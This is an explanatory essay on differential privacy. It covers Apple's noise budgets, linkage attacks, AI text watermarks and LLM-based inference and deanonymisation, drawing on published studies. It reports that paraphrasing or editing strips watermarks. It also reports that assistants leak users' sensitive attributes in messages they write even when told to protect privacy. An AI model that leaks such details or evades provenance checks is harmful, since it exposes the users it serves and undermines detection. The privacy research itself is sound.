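Apple chose to add fresh noise to each report and limit how many reports a device may send in a day. It didn't publish the privacy budgets when it introduced the system in 2016. Tang, Korolova and colleagues worked them out by decompiling the software, editing its configuration files and watching how the program responded (*Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, 2017).

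Each item had an ε of 1 or 2, in line with academic practice. But the system allowed up to 16 a day in total across the four features Apple had announced: 10 for links into apps, 4 for new words, and 1 each for emoji and search hints. The link feature did not seem to work on Macs yet, so the real daily maximum there was 6. On iPhones it was 14. The allowance refilled every day and any unused part carried over, so the total over time had no limit. Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, told reporters that anything much above 1 is "not a very reassuring guarantee", according to 9to5Mac.

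Apple's public overview, *Differential Privacy*, acknowledges that many observations of one user could in theory reveal something about that user's activity. Privacy losses add up only for an observer who can link the reports, and Apple's defense is that nobody can. According to Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale*, devices send no identifiers, and the server discards IP addresses immediately and shuffles the records, so Apple cannot tell whether two records came from the same person.

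This is a reasonable defense, but it requires users to trust Apple's server, and the point of adding noise on the device was to make that trust unnecessary. Gadotti, Annamalai and colleagues (2023) argue in *Pool Inference Attacks on Local Differential Privacy* that if Apple does break the links, the noise is mostly redundant, since unlinked raw data would protect people in most settings. That seems too strong for typed words and web addresses, which can identify a person without any link to other records.

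Gadotti and colleagues measured what an observer could learn if a person's reports stayed linked. They studied the emoji feature, in which a device sends one report a day at ε = 4. The device converts an emoji into a single marked position in a list of 1,024, then flips each position with a probability of about 12%, so more than 100 positions in a typical report are marked by mistake. The observer can't tell which emoji the person used, so they tested an easier inference, which of six skin tones the person uses most. They grouped the emoji by skin tone and calculated which group best explained all of the person's reports.

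They ran the attack on 150,000 simulated users, whose habits ranged from rarely using skin-toned emoji to always using one tone. A random guess would be right 17% of the time. The attack was right for 29% of users after a week of reports and 64% after six months. After three months, the 5% of guesses with the highest confidence were all correct. An attacker can tell which guesses to trust, so average accuracy understates the danger to people with strong habits.

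Gadotti and colleagues also scored the attack across every level of caution an attacker might choose, with 1 as a perfect score. With Apple's noise, the score rose from 0.37 after a week to 0.88 after six months. Without noise, it was 0.86 after a week, so six months of noised reports revealed about as much to this attack as one week of raw ones.

To do this well, the attacker needed to know how popular each emoji is in general, which Gadotti and colleagues estimated from a million other noised reports. Without that knowledge, the attack was right for only 31% of users after six months. They also tested the attack on data from Twitter users and found it very effective against people who often use emoji with skin tones. In a second simulation, they used the attack on reports of visited websites (ε = 8) to infer a person's politics from the news sites they read, and again did much better than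 guessing once they had enough reports.

### Budgets per report and budgets per person

Six months of emoji reports at ε = 4 add up to a total ε of 720, which is too high to guarantee any meaningful protection. The attack was still wrong about more than a third of the users, so a large total doesn't show that an attack will work.

None of these findings contradicts the mathematics. Each of Apple's emoji reports has the guarantee that goes with ε = 4, and under composition that guarantee weakens with every further report. The protection was weak because Apple chose a budget so large that a single report is already strong evidence, and because it set limits per report and per day but none per person. Premise 2 holds for a system that reuses the same noise or stops at a lifetime total, provided the total is small. It fails for a system that keeps drawing fresh noise, if someone can link the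 reports.

Published values of ε can mean quite different things depending on the unit they cover. Ted's list of deployments converts Apple's figures into a budget per user per day, which ranges from 2 for health data types to 16 for new words and for video autoplay. Microsoft has used local noise to learn how long people spend in Windows apps, with an ε of 1.672 for each six-hour period. Google's Gboard keyboard discovers new words at a local ε of 10 per word and lets each user contribute up to 60 words in 60 days, for a total of 600. Google relies on combining reports from many people and quotes an ε of 0.32 (with a tiny chance of failure) for the combined result. LinkedIn, which uses the central model, limits how many queries each marketer can make in a month and gives the same noisy answer to anyone who repeats a query on the same day.

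Apple now adds noise on people's devices when it studies how they use its AI features. In 2025 it described how it finds popular requests for Genmoji, the custom emoji that its AI draws from a text prompt. Apple asks randomly chosen devices, whose owners have opted in, whether they have seen a certain fragment of text. A device sometimes gives the true reply and sometimes a random one. For longer texts such as emails, Apple writes artificial emails with a language model and sends numerical summaries of them to a few devices. Each device compares the summaries with a few of its owner's recent emails and reports, with noise, which summary is closest. The owner's emails never leave the device.

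Apple says that it sets the noise so that "hundreds of people" must use the same term before it can be discovered. It gives neither ε nor a limit on how many times it may poll one device, and the threshold doesn't reveal either figure. If the replies were simple randomized yeses and noes, a threshold of a few hundred people would be consistent with 10,000 devices answering at ε = 1 or a million devices answering at ε = 4. Rare terms would be equally hard for Apple to discover in both cases, but a single reply would be 20 times stronger evidence about its sender in the second.

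### A server that plants the question

So far the observer has only collected reports. In federated learning, a server sends an AI model to many phones, and each phone trains it on its own data and sends back only the adjustments. A dishonest server can design the model so that these adjustments reveal something about the data.

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretically Unmasking Inference Attacks Against LDP-Protected Clients in Federated Vision Models*, studied an attack in which a server tries to determine whether a particular photo is among the training data on someone's phone. The server adds two layers to the model, which together act as a detector. The detector switches on only when the phone processes an image almost identical to that photo, and one number in the phone's reply is then nonzero.

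Without noise, this attack never fails. With local differential privacy, the phone adds noise to its images before training. The detector then fails if the noise moves the target photo too far from the original, or moves another photo close enough to trigger it. Nguyen and colleagues used the probabilities of these two events to calculate the attack's minimum success rate for a given noise method. They also proved an upper limit for every attack of this kind. This limit is the same as for guessing the truth behind one randomized answer, so the server cannot exceed it by designing the question.

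In tests on two common types of image model, the attack still had high success rates at small privacy budgets, where the noise already reduced the models' accuracy considerably. Noise strong enough to stop the attack made the models much less useful. The limit on what the server could infer held, but the people training the model may not accept the loss of accuracy that a low limit requires.

Their analysis covers a single exchange, but training usually takes many. If a phone added fresh noise to its photos in every round, the losses would add up as they do for Ruth. If it added noise once and trained only on the noised copies, everything it sent later would be computed from those copies, so by the post-processing rule the cap would stay the same whatever models the server sent.

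### Linked questions to a chatbot

People who ask a chatbot about the same private matter over several weeks are also giving repeated reports. *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looked at small businesses that ask for help with pricing. A bakery owner may want advice about a wholesale order without telling the chatbot's provider what a croissant costs to make. Several tools disguise the numbers before the prompt leaves the owner's computer, and most draw a new secret for each prompt.

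One such tool multiplies each price by a secret random number between 0.1 and 10. If the provider sees a price of $20, the true price could be anywhere from $2 to $200. If the next prompt shows the same price as $0.50, the true price must also be between $0.05 and $5, which narrows the range to $2 to $5. Each new prompt can narrow it further. By Li and colleagues' formula, the highest possible price is 100 times the lowest after one prompt, but typically only about 1.7 times the lowest after 16.

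Li and colleagues tested four disguises. Because real firms keep their costs secret, the researchers invented firms whose profit margins matched official US statistics. They assumed that the attacker knew the disguise method and the typical prices and margins in each industry. For three of the disguises, an attacker with one prompt estimated margins hardly better than someone who had only the industry figures, with a difference of −0.6 to +4.4 percentage points. The fourth disguise multiplied all of a firm's prices and costs by the same secret number, which exposed every margin at once because a margin depends only on the ratio of cost to price.

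After 16 linked prompts with fresh secrets, the attacker did significantly better against every disguise. One disguise uses a secret conversion scale to replace numbers with others in the same order. Against it, the share of margins the attacker estimated to within five points rose from 25.0% to 59.4%. When the firm kept one scale for all its prompts, the same attacker recovered 29.4 percentage points fewer of the margins than with fresh scales. Reusing a secret limits the provider to what it could learn from a single view of the numbers, as memoization does for Ruth. Reuse is safe only if that single view is safe, which rules out the shared multiplier.

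Most of these disguises have no ε, so composition sets no limit on what a long history can reveal. The exception is Preempt, a tool that adds noise under a variant of differential privacy. Li and colleagues found a flaw in its released code, which chooses the range of possible outputs based on the private number. An output of 2 is possible if the true number is 99 but not if it is 100, so a single output can rule out some values, and no finite ε allows that. The proof for Preempt's published design still holds, but the released code doesn't follow that design.

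The attacker's gains mostly persisted when the firms' numbers changed by up to 5% between prompts and when the attacker's industry figures came from a different model of the economy, though not against Preempt at ε = 0.5. The firms were invented, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real firms. The assumption that the attacker can link the prompts is more plausible here than in the study of Apple's emoji reports, because a chatbot provider normally keeps each customer's prompts together under one account.

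## Counting AI-written texts without identifying their authors

The bakery owner's prompts could reveal her costs to the chatbot's provider. A chatbot's reply can also expose the person who asked for it, because several AI companies now hide a statistical pattern, called a watermark, in their models' text. Anyone with a company's secret key can test whether a text probably came from that company's model. If a student called Tom hands in an essay written by one of these models, a teacher with access to the test can probably find out.

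Han and Hashimoto (2026) point out in *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* that many people who track AI text only need to know how common it is. Their watermark, based on randomized response, lets a key holder estimate what share of a large collection of texts came from a model, but the mark in any one text is only weak evidence about its author.

### What an ordinary watermark exposes

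A language model writes one word at a time and often has several equally good candidates for the next word. Normally a random number settles the choice. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company instead computes the choice from a secret key and the few preceding words. Readers notice no difference, but someone with the key can check whether the words match the choices the key would have produced. One matching word is weak evidence, but confidence grows with the length of the text because hundreds of matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence.

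Anthropic introduced the watermark in August 2026 to comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires companies to make AI-generated text detectable by machine. In October, Sharma (2026) reported in *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark* that OpenAI would follow, starting in the EU.

According to Anthropic, the mark contains nothing that could identify a user. But Tom's name is at the top of his essay, so if his teacher detects the mark, she can connect him to Claude. The mark doesn't show how much Claude contributed. *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (Axios, 2026) gives the example of a press office that uses Claude only to clean up or translate its own press release and ends up with an AI signature on it. Anthropic confirms that translations carry the mark, since Claude chooses every word, but says that light proofreading may leave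 too few of Claude's words for the mark to be detected.

Han and Hashimoto argue that precise detection also gives people a reason to evade it. People who want to hide their use of AI can have a second model paraphrase the text, which removes most of the signal. They would have less reason to do so if the mark couldn't expose them.

### One color for each text

Han and Hashimoto call their design the red-green sequence watermark. When Tom asks for an essay, the provider's software does the following.

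1. The model writes a complete answer.
2. A hash function combines the answer with a secret key and colors it green or red. The color has nothing to do with the meaning, and half of all possible texts are green.
3. If the answer is green, Tom receives it. If it is red, Tom receives it with probability e^−ε. Otherwise the software discards it and returns to step 1.
4. If the software reaches a preset number of attempts (20 in the main experiments), Tom receives the last answer, whatever its color.

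At ε = 1, the software accepts a red answer 37% of the time. Of 1,000 first attempts, about 500 are green and 500 are red. The software accepts all the green ones and about 184 of the red ones, so 73% of the accepted answers are green. People who write their own essays don't know the key, so about half of their essays are green by chance.

Green is therefore weak evidence that a model wrote the essay. Its likelihood ratio is 0.73/0.50, or about 1.46, and the ratio for red is about 0.54. These ratios follow from the procedure, though Han and Hashimoto don't state them. A teacher who thought there was a 10% chance that Tom had used the model would raise that to 14% if the essay was green and lower it to 5.6% if it was red.

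The formal guarantee applies the cap of local differential privacy to texts. For any text *y* and any key *k*,

e^−ε × P(*y*) ≤ Q(*y* | *k*) ≤ e^ε × P(*y*),

where P(*y*) is the probability that the model would write *y* without the watermark and Q(*y* | *k*) is the probability with it. The proof is short. The software accepts every answer with a probability between e^−ε and 1, so its average acceptance rate also lies between those values. The watermark multiplies the probability of each text by its own acceptance probability divided by the average. That factor can't be larger than e^ε or smaller than e^−ε.

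At ε = 1, a green text can multiply the odds that AI wrote it by at most 2.72, and it comes close to that only if nearly all of the model's possible answers to the prompt are red. When half are green, a green text can't double the odds, however large ε is. With a very large ε, every AI-written text would be green, but so would half of the human ones. A red text would then prove that a human wrote it, since it could not have come from the model, just as a no is proof in the one-coin survey.

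### Why not color every word

The design builds on an earlier watermark that colors words instead of whole texts and makes the model slightly more likely to choose green ones. A long text then contains hundreds of small pieces of evidence, which help catch individuals but seriously weaken their privacy. If each word in a 300-word essay had an ε of only 0.1, the privacy budgets would add up to 30, and the cap on the likelihood ratio would be about ten trillion.

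Dividing a total of 1 among the 300 words would keep the essay deniable but make each word's signal tiny. Han and Hashimoto tried a version of this and found it somewhat promising but not yet accurate enough. They instead use a single color per text, because one randomized bit from each person is enough to estimate how common something is.

Coloring whole texts requires the model to write extra answers that nobody sees. At ε = 1, it wrote fewer than 1.5 answers on average for each one delivered, and at ε = 2 or 3 it wrote about two. Anthropic says that its word-level watermark uses no extra words and has a negligible effect on speed.

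### How accurate the counts are

Suppose a school collects 1,000 essays, and a model with this watermark wrote 300 of them. At ε = 1, about 219 of the 300 are green, and so are about 350 of the other 700, making 569 in total. The school doesn't know which essays came from the model, but it can subtract the 50% that chance would produce and divide by the difference between 73% and 50%:

(0.569 − 0.50) / (0.731 − 0.50) ≈ 0.30.

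Han and Hashimoto tested this estimate with four small open models. In the main test, the models continued 500 passages of ordinary web text, and the hash covered the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each continuation. The researchers mixed watermarked and unwatermarked continuations into collections of 2,000, in which the true share of watermarked texts ranged from 10% to 90%. They repeated each test with 20 keys and 50 mixtures per key.

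At ε = 1, the average estimate was within about 0.4 percentage points of the truth. Single estimates varied more, with a mean squared error of 0.0019, or a typical error of about 4.4 points. The middle 90% of them spanned about seven points on either side. That margin was four points at ε = 2 and about three at ε = 3. An error of several points matters little if the true share is 50%, but it makes a true share of 10% hard to distinguish from 5%. Han and Hashimoto name small shares as the main difficulty.

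For an equally precise estimate, a school using the watermark needs nearly four times as many essays as the researcher needs nurses. By the same arithmetic as for the nurses, 1,000 texts at ε = 1 give a standard error of about 6.6 points, compared with 3.4 points for 1,000 nurses. The error is larger because the gap between the two groups is smaller. In the survey, 73% of users and 27% of non-users say yes. With the watermark, 73% of AI-written texts and 50% of the others are green, because the provider can't add noise to what people write themselves.

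A harder test used only 100 essays, all answering the same prompt, as in a school class. At ε = 2, the mean squared error was 0.0113, which means the estimated share was typically off by about 11 percentage points. A teacher could tell whether a few students or most of the class had used the model, but not much more. A similar test with programming problems was less accurate, especially when the true share of AI-written solutions was low.

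AI-written code is harder to count because there are fewer ways to write a correct answer. If a prompt has only one possible answer, that answer is always the same color, and the software can't make green more likely by generating another answer. The estimates then tend to be too low, and collecting more texts doesn't correct this. Han and Hashimoto showed that coloring more than half of all texts green reduces the bias but makes estimates from small samples noisier.

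In all of these tests, the unwatermarked texts came from the same models with the watermark turned off, not from people. The theory allows them to come from anywhere, as long as the collection contains enough different texts.

Editing is a bigger problem in practice. Changing even one word in the hashed part of a text gives the text a new, random color, so it is counted as human-written. If half of the 300 AI-written essays were edited this way, the estimate would fall from 30% to about 15%. Han and Hashimoto say that the watermark is sensitive to minor edits and suggest future work on hash functions that give similar texts the same color.

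### Many texts from one person

Han and Hashimoto also say that the watermark doesn't guarantee privacy if one user makes unlimited requests. They don't calculate how fast the protection weakens, but this can be calculated from their procedure.

Suppose Tom hands in 20 essays, and a model wrote either all of them or none. At ε = 1, with half of the possible answers green, each green essay multiplies the odds that he used the model by 1.46, and each red one by 0.54. If the model wrote them all, about 14.6 will be green on average, and the odds will typically grow by a factor of about 9. A teacher who began with even odds would then put the probability at about 90%, and one who began at 10% would put it at about 50%. The result depends heavily on chance, since 12 green essays would slightly favor Tom, while 17 would be evidence of about 100 to 1 against him.

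The watermark reduces privacy more slowly than repeated survey answers do. Ten fresh answers at ε = 1 typically raised the odds a hundredfold, and it would take about 42 watermarked texts to do the same. At ε = 2, the setting in the essay test, 20 texts would typically raise the odds about 700-fold.

Han and Hashimoto explain that reusing one noisy answer, as Chrome did, doesn't work for the watermark. If the software drew "green" for Tom once and then made all his essays green, he would stand out, because a student who wrote 20 essays without the model would have about a one-in-a-million chance of all 20 being green. Chrome could reuse answers safely because browsers with and without a given homepage both added noise. A provider could stop marking a user's texts after the first few, but it would then undercount the heaviest users.

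### The case for detecting individual texts

A watermark that can't show whether Tom used AI doesn't help a teacher who has to grade him. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, the computer scientist Aaronson, who devised an early text watermark at OpenAI in 2022, writes that academic colleagues have been "begging" him for a way to tell whether students use AI to cheat. Honest students compete with cheaters for grades and university places, and knowing that 30% of the class used a model doesn't help them.

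The blogger Mowshowitz argues that readers generally benefit from knowing whether a text is AI-written, and that many people who object to watermarks don't want to get caught. He accepts some objections, including that a cheat who removes the mark could use the clean result as a defense, but he expects few people to go to that trouble.

European rules also favor individual detection. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) promise to let people check whether particular content came from their systems, and to demonstrate low error rates. A detector that treated every green text as AI-written would wrongly flag half of all human texts and, at ε = 1, miss 27% of the AI-written ones. The red-green sequence watermark therefore couldn't replace the one that signatories promised. Using both would protect nobody, because the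 stronger mark would still be in the text.

The Code lets companies limit who can test free-form text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists regulators, police, journalists, researchers and schools among those who can apply to use its detector. This keeps the test from the general public, but Tom's school can apply.

Even a perfect detector wouldn't settle most disputes about cheating. *Watermarks are not the solution* (Earp, 2026) summarizes a paper Earp wrote with three colleagues, which argues that AI-influenced wording may be a poor guide to how much of the thinking a person did. If a student wrote an essay in Spanish and had Claude translate it, the text would be strongly marked but full of her own ideas. Detecting AI use in individual texts is most useful where a rule forbids any AI help, as in some exams. In other cases, a teacher would still need to ask how the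 student used the model.

### Why noise suits the counting problem

Han and Hashimoto's watermark works because the only secret is whether a model wrote the text. The color reveals nothing about Tom's identity or his prompt. Chrome's homepage reports had to carry far more information.

The provider also chooses the answer before Tom sees it, so he doesn't have to follow a procedure or remember a coin flip, and a suspicious teacher can't accuse him of cheating with the coin. But Tom has to trust the provider, because it knows that its own model wrote the essay and he has no easy way to check that it hasn't added a second mark.

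Finally, some questions are about large groups of texts. Han and Hashimoto cite research on how many scientific articles and peer reviews involve AI, and on models that deteriorate when developers train them on AI-written text. In these cases nobody needs to identify an author, and there are usually enough texts for the noise to average out.

However, the provider can control only what the watermark reveals. Companies such as Pangram sell software that recognizes AI text by its typical phrasing and needs no key. The ε guarantee covers only the difference between a model's watermarked and unwatermarked text, so it doesn't limit what a reader can infer from features that both share. Tom's teacher could still conclude from an essay's style that a model wrote it, no matter how small ε is.

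## Inference from information that was never noised

Tom's teacher could judge his essay by its style, which the watermark's ε doesn't cover. Similarly, Ruth's manager could draw on the auxiliary information that Premise 3 sets aside, such as her public posts, to which no noise was added.

### When posts outweigh the coins

Suppose the manager initially thinks there is a 10% chance that Ruth uses drugs, or odds of 1:9. Then he reads a nurses' forum where she posts under her own name. Over the past year she has joked about working on three hours' sleep, asked how long a painkiller stays in the blood, complained about a suspicious pharmacist and tried to sell a watch in a hurry. Suppose each kind of post is three times as common among nurses who use drugs as among those who don't, and that within each group the four occur independently. The four posts together have a likelihood ratio of 3 ×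 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. The odds become 81:9, so the manager now puts the chance at 90%.

No single post is stronger evidence than one yes in the two-coin survey. The evidence from many posts accumulates, as it does with repeated survey answers, but no one has set a privacy budget to limit it.

Now Ruth takes part in the survey and says no. At ε = ln 3, a no divides the odds by three, from 9:1 to 3:1, so the manager still thinks there is a 75% chance that she uses drugs. The coins worked as intended, since her answer changed his odds by only a factor of three. But Ruth would have to say no four times in all, with fresh coins each time, to bring his estimate back to 10%.

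If she has never used drugs, the noise also hurts her, because it weakens a no as evidence just as it weakens a yes. With less noise, at ε = 4, a no would have cut the estimated probability that she has used drugs from 90% to 14%.

### Why differential privacy allows the inference

The manager combined a general pattern (nurses who post such things are more likely to use drugs) with the fact that Ruth posted them. Noise in the survey isn't meant to hide general patterns, since people run surveys to find them.

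This is why the cancer study that raised a smoker's insurance premiums didn't count as a breach of the smoker's privacy. In an earlier version of the example, Dwork (2011), one of the inventors of differential privacy, points out that the finding also helps the smoker, because she joins a program to quit.

Suppose 10,000 smokers use the two-coin method to report whether they have a lung disease. If Mary's answer changed from no to yes, the estimated share with the disease would rise by only 2 × 1/10,000, or 0.02 percentage points, so her insurer would set the same premium either way. A rule that kept the insurer from learning that smokers are at higher risk would also keep doctors from learning it.

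### Whether such an inference violates privacy

This question became a public dispute in 2021, when the US Census Bureau released test data showing how differential privacy would alter its census tables. A team led by Kenny used the data to predict people's race from their surnames and addresses, and checked the predictions against the records of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina. Predictions based on the noised data were as accurate as those based on the 2010 census data. The team concluded that the new system might not protect everyone's privacy.

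Ten experts, including three of the four inventors of differential privacy, replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021) that the team had mistaken a success for a failure. They argue that using the link between smoking and cancer to make an inference about 40-year-old "Mr. S" can't have violated his privacy, because scientists knew of that link before he was born. To hold otherwise, they write, is "to define science to be a privacy attack". They add that the prediction about a voter changes if she changes her name or moves across the country, so it describes how names and places relate to ethnicity in a population, not anything learned about her from the census.

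Kifer and Machanavajjhala had raised a more technical objection ten years earlier. Their "no free lunch" theorem shows that no method can give both privacy and useful results without assumptions about how the data arose. In a contrived example, the manager knows that Ruth uses drugs only if more than a quarter of the hospital's nurses do. He could then learn something about Ruth from any accurate estimate of the hospital's rate, however the researcher produced it. To rule this out, the researcher has to assume that nobody has such knowledge or that the facts aren't related in that way.

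In a less contrived case, ten nurses on one ward share a supply of pills, so that either all of them use drugs or none do, and the manager knows this. One of them, Ruth, refuses to take part in the survey, and the other nine randomize their answers with two coins. Their answers tell the manager as much about Ruth as nine separately randomized answers from her would. If the nurses do use drugs, yeses will outnumber noes by 4.5 on average, which typically raises the odds that Ruth uses drugs 140-fold. The manager's probability that she does would rise from 10% to about 94%, although she never answered.

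This inference concerns ten particular people, so it isn't general science like the link between smoking and cancer. Machanavajjhala (2012), in a lecture on the theorem titled *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy*, uses such correlations to argue for privacy definitions that fit a particular sort of data. He and Kifer proposed one called Pufferfish, in which designers write down which secrets they want to protect and what they assume about how people's data are related.

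Ghosh and Kleinberg (2017), in *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms*, studied the largest factor by which a published result could change an observer's belief about one person's data, given what the observer believed beforehand. When people's data are independent of each other, this factor equals the cap that differential privacy sets. It can be far larger when the observer is unsure about a fact that applies to the whole population, such as the cancer rate among smokers.

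Between these extremes, Ghosh and Kleinberg prove that the gap stays modest if the links between people are weak or if each person has strong links with only a few others. The mathematics is the same as for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with its neighbors. A magnet can change state abruptly, and an observer's possible inferences can likewise jump when ε rises slightly past a critical value. A designer who finds one value of ε safe therefore can't assume that a slightly larger one is safe too.

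Han and Wang reject the smoking argument in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*. They hold that if someone accurately infers Alice's HIV status from noised statistics and she wants to keep it private, her privacy is breached even if her record was never in the data. They study an observer who knows Alice's age, job and similar details, and who gets noised counts of how many people in a database match her and how many of those have the disease. Dividing the second count by the first estimates the chance that Alice has it.

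This works better on larger groups. With one of the noise settings Han and Wang consider, each count is typically off by about 35. If 700 people out of a group of 1,000 have the disease, the observer's estimate will usually land within about four points of 70%. In a group of 100, the same noise would make the estimate nearly worthless. Han and Wang prove that as a group grows, the noised share converges on the true one. More noise would prevent this, but it would also ruin the statistics for everybody else. They conclude that differential privacy can't deliver both privacy and usefulness if inference counts as a breach. The experts who defended the census could accept all of this mathematics and still deny that inference is a breach.

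The legal scholars Wachter and Mittelstadt, cited in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026), argue that privacy law neglects inferred data, which automated systems can use to build sensitive profiles of people without having their names. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) treats any inference of a sensitive fact that the person never chose to share as a violation, because the recipient can't unlearn it.

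The disagreement is partly about whose conduct we are judging when we talk about privacy. As a standard for the researcher, the view of Bun and colleagues seems right. She added the noise honestly, and it would be strange to blame her for what the manager read on a forum, or to forbid her to publish the 30% estimate because it might change his mind about somebody. Kifer came close to this view in his 2022 paper with Abowd, which doesn't count general knowledge as a breach. But the smoking example is the easiest case for this view, because the insurer already knows that Mary smokes and nobody asks how it found out. In Ruth's case, the manager gets his facts from posts that she wrote for other nurses. Both sides agree that noise in the survey won't prevent the manager's inference, whether or not it counts as a privacy breach, and Premise 3 requires preventing it.

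### Whether noise from a few people would help

The predictor itself would barely weaken if a few of the people in its training data had added noise to their answers. Suppose a company trains software on 1,000 nurses who post like Ruth and have honestly said whether they use drugs. If 900 say yes, the software gives anyone who posts like Ruth a 90% chance of using drugs. If ten of the 1,000 had used two coins instead of answering honestly, the expected share of yeses would be 89.8%.

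If all 1,000 had used the coins, the share would be about 70%. But the company knows how the coins work, so it would apply the researcher's formula, 2 × (0.70 − 0.25), and recover 90%, give or take three points. Each nurse's answer would be deniable, but the prediction about Ruth would hardly change. Kenny's team found the same in North Carolina, where the predictor was as accurate with the noise in the census data as without it.

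Much stronger noise, such as ε = 0.1, could hide the pattern, but nearly everyone would have to add it. If the company could pick out 500 honest answers, those would be enough for an estimate accurate to within a point or two. So people like Ruth can't protect themselves by adding noise unless most of the others do too, and the others may have no reason to.

An observer with a language model doesn't need the company's survey. The model has already learned from the text of an enormous number of people, and the observer can use it to make inferences about someone whose text was not in its training data.

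### What language models infer from ordinary text

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gave the first thorough demonstration that language models can infer personal details from ordinary text. In one example, a commenter complains about always getting stuck at a nasty intersection waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make that maneuver.

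Staab and colleagues collected 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users and spent about 112 hours working out by hand what they could about each user's age, sex, location, birthplace, education, occupation, income and relationship status. They then had nine language models guess the same attributes. GPT-4 agreed with the human labels 85.5% of the time on its first guess and 95.2% of the time within three guesses. It did best on sex (98%) and birthplace (93%) and worst on income (63%). Unlike the model, the human labelers could use search engines and see which forum each comment came from. The researchers estimate that using the model cost a hundredth as much as human labor and took 1/240 of the time.

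These figures measure agreement with careful human readers, who could have been wrong about the users. The readers also left out labels they were unsure of, so the test over-represents users whose writing reveals a lot about them. Still, the finding does not look exaggerated after three years of better models. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) compares models and finds that larger ones generally infer more than smaller ones of the same family, although size does not predict inference ability well across families.

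Newer studies have tested chatbot conversations, which tend to be more intimate than forum posts. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model drew an average of nine personal attributes from each of 240 synthetic conversations. Its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and its first three guesses included the right answer 94.3% of the time. Its first guess was somewhat less accurate for mental health attributes than for facts such as age and marital status, which people usually state plainly.

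Zaman and Garimella paid people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories. They removed the messages in which users described themselves outright, then had an openly available model guess the country, gender and age bracket of the remaining 1,057 users. The model's F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false labels and is 1 at best, was 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. Most of what it could infer about country and gender came from the first 5% of a user's history.

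The model's errors in that study matter as much as its successes. It classified half of the women as men. It assigned the wrong nationality to about a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis, often labeling them American or British, and it failed to identify anyone aged 45 or over as being that old. Its written explanations treated technical topics as a sign of a man and fluent English as a sign of an American. The model therefore violated the privacy of people who fit the stereotypes and created false profiles of those who didn't.

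Likelihood ratios let us compare these results with Ruth's coins. If GPT-4's 98% accuracy at guessing sex were the same for men and women, one guess would have a ratio of about 44, making it as strong as a survey answer at ε = 3.8. But when the model in the ChatGPT study guesses "man", the ratio is at most 2, because it also guesses "man" for half of all women. That guess is weaker evidence than one yes from Ruth's coins. An observer who can't tell a strong guess from a weak one may trust both equally.

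None of these studies measured drug use, so the 81 in Ruth's example remains an assumption. Huang and colleagues have the most recent evidence on similarly sensitive facts. They tested AI assistants that know a good deal about their users and write messages for them, so the revealing text comes from the assistant rather than the person. When an assistant books a hotel for a user with diabetes, for example, it may ask for a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. A travel coordinator can work out from these requests that the user has diabetes, even though the assistant didn't mention it.

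The researchers built 950 such cases from ten invented people, ten sensitive attributes (including illnesses, pregnancy, religion and money trouble) and ten routine errands, none of which required the assistant to use the sensitive information. A second model read only the messages and guessed the sensitive attribute. They told the assistants to protect privacy, and three of the strongest, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, named the attribute in fewer than 1% of cases. The second model still inferred it in 25%, 16% and 16% of cases respectively.

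Huang and colleagues counted a case if any of five sample messages allowed the attribute to be guessed within three tries, so the risk from one message is lower. They also subtracted lucky guesses, which they estimated using messages from assistants that had no sensitive information, so the remaining leaks came from information the assistants had. Ruth could say nothing about her health online and take part only in surveys with strong noise, and her own software could still reveal hints about it to her employer.

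### Linking pseudonymous accounts

If Ruth posted under a pseudonym, the manager would first have to find out which account is hers. This has protected most people adequately, mainly because nobody would spend hours searching. Besides using agents to name Hacker News users from their posts, Lermen and colleagues ran three larger tests of whether AI can match accounts in bulk.

They report precision, the share of proposed matches that are correct, and recall, the share of people with a match whom the system correctly matches. A cautious attacker wants high precision and accepts missing some people. For comparison, they adapted a well-known older method that researchers had used to identify Netflix customers from supposedly anonymous film ratings.

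The first test used 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News. After removing the links and other direct identifiers, the researchers had the system look for each owner among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. At 99% precision, it found 45% of them, compared with 0.1% for the older method. At 90% precision, increasing the number of candidate accounts from 1,000 to 89,000 lowered recall only from 68% to 55%.

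In the second, harder test, the researchers split the posts of 9,781 Reddit users into those from the main film forum and those from smaller film forums, and kept only the users' opinions of films. At 90% precision, the system matched 8.5% of the users. It matched 3% of those who had mentioned one film in both sets and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

In the third test, Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' comments by date, with a one-year gap, as if each person had abandoned one account and opened another. The system searched for 5,000 people among 10,000 candidates and found a third of the 5,000 at 99% precision. The older method found almost nobody, even at 90% precision. The researchers estimate that recall would be about 35% at 90% precision with a million candidates, but they call this a coarse extrapolation.

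Across the tests, the best recall at 90% precision was 68%. As with the Hacker News agents, this probably overstates the risk for someone who is trying to hide, partly because two halves of one account are more alike than a person's official and secret accounts. Lermen and colleagues think that precision carries over to real cases better than recall does, because a well-calibrated system that can't find Ruth should return no match instead of naming someone else. They also say that the designers of differential privacy had structured databases in mind, and that it doesn't account for attacks of this type.

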